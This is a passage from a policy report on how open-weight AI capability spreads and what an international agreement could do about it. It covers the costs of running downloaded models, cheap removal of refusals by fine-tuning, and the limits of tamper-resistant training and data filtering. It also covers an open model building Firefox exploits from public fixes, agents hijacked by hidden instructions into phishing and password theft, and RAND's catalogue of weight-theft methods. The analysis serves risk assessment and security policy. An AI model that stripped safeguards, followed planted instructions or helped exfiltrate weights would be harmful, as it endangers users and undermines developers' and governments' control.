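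No developer has committed to keeping downloadable models behind the best closed ones for any length of time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot waited 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights. The rest of the lag exists only because the companies that publish weights have not yet caught up, and it would disappear if one of them did or if a leading closed developer published its weights.

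An agreement that relies on the window should therefore plan for a short one, regardless of the average. K3.1 Pro became downloadable 64 days after the first closed model of its level came out. That is a little over half the four months' notice that Finke recommends for leaving an agreement.

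## What can people do with downloaded weights, and what does it cost?

Someone who downloads a model pays only to run it and, if they want it to behave differently, to adapt it. Both can be far cheaper than developing a leading system, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. One team removed a large model's refusals for under $200, and another had an open-weight model build attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each.

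### Running a model

To produce one token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, which is a third of what it takes to train on one. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token it generates takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Dividing R1's training total by this figure shows how much text the same amount of computing could produce:

(4 × 10²⁴) ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³, or 54 trillion tokens

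AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. Training R1 took about as much computing as running it for 540,000 attempts of that length. The true number of attempts is somewhat lower, because this estimate ignores the extra computing that very long texts require. Sixteen H100s would need about eight years to repeat R1's training at the speed assumed in the earlier table, but they could run R1 as soon as someone had loaded the weights.

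With the largest models, the main obstacle is memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the chips have to hold all of them. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its parameters rounded to 4 bits, which keeps the file fairly small:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = 2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

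K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips. The table compares K3 with smaller open-weight models, assuming 4 bits per parameter and the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100s for the weights alone | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | $560,000 |
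| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 7 | $220,000 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | 2 | $62,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 1 | $31,000 |

These are minimum figures. The K3 file is actually 1.56 terabytes, and the chips also need working memory for every conversation in progress. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, suggests at least 2 terabytes of memory, which would take 25 H100s. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* estimates that the K2.6 model can run on eight H100s, the usual number in one server.

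Newer hardware makes this easier. Dell's version of Moonshot AI's download page lists K3 as compatible with a Dell server that uses Nvidia's B300 chips, which have much more memory than H100s. Good models are also getting smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of the model that worried Anthropic in September, has a licence that permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

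People who can't afford the chips can rent them, or pay a company that already runs the model. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, one of AISI's 100-million-token attacks cost $1.19. Customers of such a company give up some privacy.

### Removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals takes very little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several early experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, with less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with only about 100 harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the method used by Yang and colleagues preserved the model's other abilities.

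More recent safety training can still be undone. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that a short round of additional training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.

Closed models are vulnerable too if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. Zhan and colleagues used 340 examples to remove GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But a developer can screen the examples customers submit and can withdraw the service.

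Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as ordinary instructions and answers, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change, so a company could adapt a model for customer service and publish a less safe version without realising it.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

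A government assessing an open-weight model should therefore assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and ask what the model can do without them.

### Making a model more dangerous

Adding new abilities to a model takes more money and skill than removing its refusals. Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how far an attacker could get with gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing.

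They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on competition problems.

The results were fairly reassuring. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser. Even with the extra training, it could not match human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered model to be below "High" risk for both biology and hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level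 when it can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. The start-up Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its open-weight model Inkling. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that versions trained to comply with harmful requests were comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help with hacking or weapons.

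Both companies took into account how much their model would add to what people could already download. That is sensible for a developer judging a single release, but every release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series could add up to a large increase in danger even if each one added only a little.

A worst-case test also can't cover everything that people might later do with the weights. OpenAI tested fairly modest additional training on a model that had already had a lot of it. A developer can sometimes go much further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal more training after the main run. On Moonshot's in-house test of hacking ability, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro with no material removed solved 90.5%.

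Moonshot hasn't disclosed what the additional training cost, and few others could have done it. But K3's weights had been public since July, so a state with enough chips and skilled researchers could have attempted something similar. The earlier caution about fine-tuning still applies to someone with a few chips and a small budget, but much less to a government or a large company.

### Safeguards that survive the download

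Researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily undo their safeguards, but this "tamper-resistant training" has mostly failed so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier methods and finds that attackers can consistently defeat them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. One well-known method also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that newer defences still fail against simple attacks.

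O'Brien and colleagues had more success by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A simple program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list about biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

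The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology and just as well on everything else. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, more than ten times better than the other defences in the study.

By the rule of thumb for training, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three and a half hours on one H100. Those tokens amount to about 1/1,800 of the number originally used to train the model. Filtering should therefore stop casual users, and perhaps small groups that struggle to collect the right material, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would stop a state willing to spend a hundred times as much.

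People can also get around the filtering without any training by supplying the missing information along with the question, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence helped against this, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Their models were small, and the test questions were a harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge.

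OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It cut the amount of biology in several of the model's training datasets by about half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as expected from its general ability. The two results are compatible because halving the supply of documents still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them.

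Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, before releasing the model, Moonshot noticed it was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice problems. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Then it tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each.

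The removal lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. For comparison, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's figure of 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model.

The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program, find out why it crashes and keep trying fixes has most of what it needs to attack that program. Developers can remove facts about a particular virus and leave the rest of a model's knowledge of biology fairly intact, but they can't remove debugging from a model they want to sell to programmers. A filter is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, though even for biology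 nobody has shown that it would hold in a frontier model.

Modular training, a more ambitious idea, would confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer would leave out of the public file. If it worked, a company could sell the complete model to approved laboratories and still publish the version without that part. Clark reports that Thinking Machines is researching "how to decouple intelligence from dangerous capability". He describes its ideas as speculative, so an agreement can't yet rely on modular training.

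### Breaking into Firefox for $1,000

Benchmarks and simulated networks are only a rough guide to what an attacker can achieve against real software. The best evidence on real software comes from Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that were public when each new version of Firefox came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours to work out how to attack that version.

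It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither the model nor any of the companies hosting it refused or intervened. Epoch AI described the work as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

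The figure of about $1,000 per attack excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for running the attacks. A criminal group would have to do some of that work too, but each attack after that would be cheap.

The model's success was also partly luck, because its attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't find that very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

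Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to build eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The two experiments used different methods, so their success rates aren't comparable. But nobody can choose who uses GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic could with Mythos Preview.

### AI that adapts other AI

Wallace and colleagues assumed that a serious attacker would need expertise in machine learning. That assumption is getting weaker because AI models are learning to do the fine-tuning themselves. A benchmark called PostTrainBench measures this by giving an AI system an open-weight model, a single chip and ten hours to train the model further, then scoring how well the model performs.

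In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%. By March 2026 the best score was 23.2%, and in August 2026 a system from the start-up Intology, built on Claude Opus 5, reached 44.7%. The human baseline is 51.1%, which Clark expected AI to pass before the end of 2026. Intology's system had already done better than the human-tuned version of one small model when it was given more than 4,000 hours of H100 time instead of ten.

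Open-weight models can do this work too. In Moonshot's tests, the open-weight K3 scored 36.6%, ahead of the closed GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6% and behind Claude Fable 5 at 41.4%. Anyone who has downloaded K3 therefore has a reasonably competent assistant for adapting other models, and no developer can block that use.

PostTrainBench doesn't measure dangerous skills, and its task of improving a model within ten hours on one chip is much smaller than what Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Still, a small state with chips but few AI researchers should find it easier each year to adapt the models it downloads.

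### Who gains what

An individual with a few tens of thousands of dollars can run one or two copies of a mid-sized model privately, or rent time on a bigger one. That may be enough for hacking, because one working exploit can be used against every user who hasn't updated. Defenders also benefit. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this benefit, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week.

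A large company or a state can run many copies at once. The 1,000 H100s that a non-party might buy for $31 million could hold about 40 copies of K3, at 25 chips each, and each copy can work on many tasks simultaneously. The owner could use some copies to search for flaws in foreign software and others to work on better training methods. It could also fine-tune the model on its own secret data, which it would be reluctant to send to a foreign company.

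Chips still matter after a release because they limit how much a state can do with a capability, but they no longer determine whether the state has it. A non-party with 1,000 H100s would need years to train a model like K3 from scratch, if it could do so at all, but it can download K3 and run it within days.

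## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show about how AI capability spreads?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Within ten days, American companies were offering it to their own customers. Over the following months, several Chinese developers that had kept their best models closed began publishing weights too. R1 is good evidence of how fast a model spreads once someone has released it. Some people also take it as proof that chip controls can't stop other countries from training advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence for that.

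### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, which it had released a month earlier. Along with R1's weights, it released an experimental version called R1-Zero, six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and a paper explaining the method. R1's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. V3's original licence had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

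The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the company trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A program checked the answers and gave each one a reward, and the training method compared each reward with those of the other answers in the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

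Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, without anyone having to write model solutions. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

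R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 more. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's closed model o1, but o1 did much better on a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek made the six smaller models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the same 800,000 examples.

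### What the training cost

Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day after the release. An article from Tufts University attributes the fall mainly to fear that advanced AI would need far fewer chips than investors had thought. DeepSeek's own papers give the following costs, assuming an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
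| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The R1 figures also omit preparatory work on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips. Salaries are missing too. Renting chips for two months is also much cheaper than buying them. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have cost more than $60 million to buy at the 2025 price of an H100.

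The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported is believable, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict that V3 would take about 2.5 million, close to the reported figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. Llama took 11 times as many hours mostly because it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses.

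Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of its best chips in October 2022. The H800 does the arithmetic used in AI training about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned H800 exports to China as well in October 2023.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest that a non-party with 1,000 H800s would need about four months to repeat the work at the speed DeepSeek achieved. The earlier estimate for 1,000 H100s was 47 days. But V3's weights were already public, and the steps from V3 to R1 took only 5% of the total chip-hours. The two main reinforcement-learning runs used 512 chips for less than 12 days in total. A state with that many chips and enough skilled researchers could have attempted the same steps, although it would have had to collect its own questions with checkable answers.

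### How the weights and the method spread

Nine days after R1's release, Microsoft announced in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) that it had added the model to its cloud service. Amazon offered R1 by the following day and later reported that thousands of its customers had deployed the model since late January. Customers could also run the model without a cloud company. The Stack reports that the full model needs at least 800 gigabytes of memory, and that Amazon demonstrated it on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

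R1 became the most-liked model ever on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but most of the growth in downloads of Chinese open-weight models came from Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models and found that total downloads of Chinese models grew from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, of which Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million. Total downloads of American models grew from 177 million to 723 million over the same period.

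DeepSeek did better among large models, which many people use through a hosting company. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% of open-model use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. They include automated tests that fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company that serves a model to millions of customers may have downloaded it only once. About three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than R1. The totals matter little for an agreement because a state outside it needs only one copy of a model.

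In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Two months later, the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face calls it the leading American open-weight model at the time.

The spread of the method is harder to count. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes R1's training stage by stage, so any competent team can study it. But the method needs a strong model to start from. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a model already has considerable potential for reasoning, and that training can bring it out if there are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. For a team that can't train a strong model itself, the method is useful mainly because other companies publish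 their models.

### How R1 changed other developers' plans

R1's release also encouraged other companies to publish their weights. Zixuan Li, a director at Zhipu, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* that the company kept its flagship model's weights private in 2024, but concluded from R1 that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money by selling access to it. He added that many American customers would not use a Chinese company's hosted service but might run its model on their own chips or through an American host.

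Other companies also released more open models. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on the platform in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many as before. Moonshot, which had mostly kept its models closed, started publishing them too. Baidu's change was striking because its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

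R1 probably sped up an existing trend. Alibaba was publishing Qwen models well before 2025, and Lambert and Brand find that developers were already choosing them as a base for new models in 2024. Some companies still kept important models closed. Cheung and Wang give ByteDance's Doubao models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max as examples, and report that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers wanted revenue from selling access.

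Still, Li's account is direct evidence that one release led to others, and the later models were far more capable. Zhipu later published GLM-5.3, which built the Firefox attacks described in the previous section, and Moonshot published Kimi K3. For a government worried about dangerous capabilities, R1's influence on these companies may matter more than anything people did with R1 itself.

### What American government testers found

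In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, so the results don't reflect any filters on that service.

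When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

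The hijacking result is mainly a warning to users of DeepSeek's models, who would be the victims. The jailbreak result matters more for misuse, but it exaggerates the difference between DeepSeek's models and American open-weight ones. One of the American models was gpt-oss, whose refusals are easy to remove by fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in R1. They rate its built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's. They rate it higher when R1 is combined with a separate risk-control system, but private users can leave that system out.

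CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. The American commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates, which is a reason for some caution about its emphasis. GPT-5 was also seven months newer than R1.

These results don't show that R1 could help someone cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's worst-case tests suggest it probably couldn't, at least in biology, where R1 scored slightly below the altered gpt-oss, which the company's advisers didn't consider high-risk. R1 is therefore evidence of what can happen after a release, but not of how much damage a more dangerous model would do.

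### Does R1 show that smaller states can train at the frontier?

R1's weights spread by the release route, and its example led other companies to publish their weights too. Only R1's published method supports the training route, and it helps most when someone starts from another company's weights.

R1 also came from China, which any serious agreement would need to include anyway. If China were a member, a release like R1 would mean that a member state had allowed one of its own developers to publish the weights. The agreement could address that with a rule on releases, without adding more states. R1 would be evidence that an agreement needs more members only if it showed that states with much less computing power than China could do what DeepSeek did.

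There is little sign that many states can train large models themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. Most governments that want their own AI therefore start with a downloaded model. Cheung and Wang report that Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. That doesn't prove Singapore couldn't train a large model itself, because states have little reason to pay for training while good weights are free. If the releases stopped, some of the richer states might try.

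Gomes nevertheless thinks export controls can't by themselves prevent capable models from emerging, because DeepSeek built R1, a model close to the frontier, despite American controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes a similar argument from V3's efficiency. If they are right, an agreement can't rely on withholding chips from states that refuse to join.

R1 is a weak test of that claim, because the H800 was legal to export to China for much of 2023. DeepSeek's success shows that the first version of the controls was too loose, but it is weaker evidence of what a complete ban would achieve. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2026 he told investors that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. He may have overstated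 the gap, since NIST estimates the American lead at roughly eight months. But even by NIST's estimate, China is behind despite its engineers and its own chip industry, and a small country outside the agreement would have neither.

The argument against chip controls is stronger for capabilities that stay dangerous as they age. At the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that MIRI's draft cites, R1's requirement would have dropped about eightfold by December 2026, 23 months after its release:

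2,935,000 chip-hours ÷ 3^(23/12) ≈ 360,000 chip-hours

A non-party state with 1,000 H800s could do that much computing in about 15 days. It would still need a team that had mastered the newer methods, and it would get a model at the level of January 2025. If a model at that level had been able to help novices build biological weapons, chip controls would have delayed the state by a couple of years, but R1's release put the weights within its reach immediately.

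## Do leaked or stolen weights spread a capability in the same way as a release?

DeepSeek chose to publish R1, but a developer's weights can also be leaked or stolen. If somebody posts them online, the capability spreads much as it would after a deliberate release. But if a government steals the weights and keeps them secret, only that government gains the capability, as if it had trained the model itself.

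### Leak, theft and sale

A public leak may spread more slowly than a release at first. Hosting companies sold access to Kimi K3 from the day its weights came out, but a company that did the same with a leaked model would risk a lawsuit. Developers who publish a model also explain how to run it, but someone with only the file needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that the structure of the weights might reveal this. These obstacles are unlikely to delay a capable state or criminal group for long.

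A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep them to itself, since sharing them would give up its advantage and might expose the theft. It also wouldn't make much money from them. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Secret theft therefore resembles training by a state outside the agreement, except that chip controls don't prevent it and only limit how many copies of the model the thief can run.

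A thief gets less than the state that trained the model, because it doesn't get the team that could build the next one. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The thief could itself be a party to the agreement, so adding members wouldn't solve the problem of theft.

When an insider sells the weights, how far they spread depends on the buyer. An intelligence service would probably keep them secret, but a criminal group might resell them. The insider may also still have a copy to sell to someone else, and each new holder could leak the weights.

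### The known cases

RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of LLaMA to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within days somebody had put them online. In January 2024, a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a leaked Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had posted it. Nobody had to break into the developer's computers in either case, because the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

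There appears to be no publicly confirmed leak or theft of a frontier model's weights from 2025 or 2026. The closest cases involve other secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction of Linwei Ding, who was accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. An agreement would face the same difficulty, because a state can prove that an employee took something but not who, if anyone, directed the theft.

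The other case is an alleged attempt at eavesdropping. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a charge against an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors say, hid a recorder behind a television in a room where executives discussed unpublished research. OpenAI staff found it about two days later. A recorder can capture a discussion of a research method, but it can't copy terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider methods harder to protect than weights because someone can learn them from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

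The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND warns that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A secret theft can close the preparation window for one adversary without the warning that a public leak gives everyone.

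### 38 ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 methods an attacker could use to obtain a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, stealing passwords or finding a poorly protected extra copy. Others involve breaking into buildings, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or bribing and blackmailing staff. The most extreme is a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

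The experts then judged how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged eight of the methods infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND defined a security level to match each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
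| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four independent layers |
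| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a well-guarded data centre does little to protect a model's weights if an engineer has left a second copy somewhere less secure.

Developers do have one advantage, which is that the files are huge. If the hardware let only 100 kilobytes leave each second, copying K3's weights would take about six months:

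time to copy = file size ÷ output rate = (1.56 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (10⁵ bytes per second) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds

Any limit on data leaving the data centre must still let customers' answers out. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at roughly four bytes each, has to send out about 4 megabytes per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy out the weights in four and a half days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

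### How secure are the developers?

There is little public evidence about which security level developers have reached. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimates that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stresses that none of this is public, so the estimate is one specialist's judgment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the basic protections for their research methods, and that the strongest protections might require help from governments. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

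Experts disagree on how much security is enough. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

If Thiergart is right, most developers could keep out opportunistic hackers but were still working on protection against their own employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them. SL3 is meant to stop an employee from leaking weights for everyone to download, whereas keeping out a leading state takes SL4 or SL5. This is fairly good news for an agreement, because a public leak spreads a capability furthest and is one of the cheaper losses to prevent. However, a state that stole a model might also publish it to damage the company or country that depended on keeping it closed.

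### A duty to protect weights

A ban on releasing dangerous models would work only as well as the security of every developer that has one. As an illustration, suppose ten developers each have a 3% chance per year of a public leak, independently of one another:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

If one of the ten companies is careless and has a 30% chance of its weights being leaked or stolen, the chance of this happening to at least one company rises to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why an agreement can't leave security to each company's discretion.

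The ban would also have to protect versions of a model that the developer never meant to publish. For example, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for the Kimi K3.1 Pro it released, and a leak of the unfiltered version would immediately undo that precaution.

For now, developers mostly decide how to manage such risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but describe most risk management as voluntary. Governments may not hear about a failure. LawAI, which studies AI law, examined an AI incident that caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and found it unclear whether existing American state laws covered it. The group objects to laws that require a report only under complicated conditions, because officials often need the report to tell whether those conditions are met.

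An agreement that bans release should therefore also require developers to protect their weights in a way that other parties can check. RAND's security levels would be a useful starting point, although RAND says they are not a complete standard. The parties could set a minimum level for each dangerous capability and require a register of every copy of the weights. The register should include copies held by customers and approved researchers, because both known leaks came from such people. Outside specialists could then test the protection by trying to steal the weights, as RAND recommends from SL4 upwards.

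Developers would also have to report leaks and thefts quickly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a channel in September to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI. The two states could use it for leaked or stolen weights if they agreed that these count as incidents. Other states would need the warning too, since a leaked model could be used to attack anyone.

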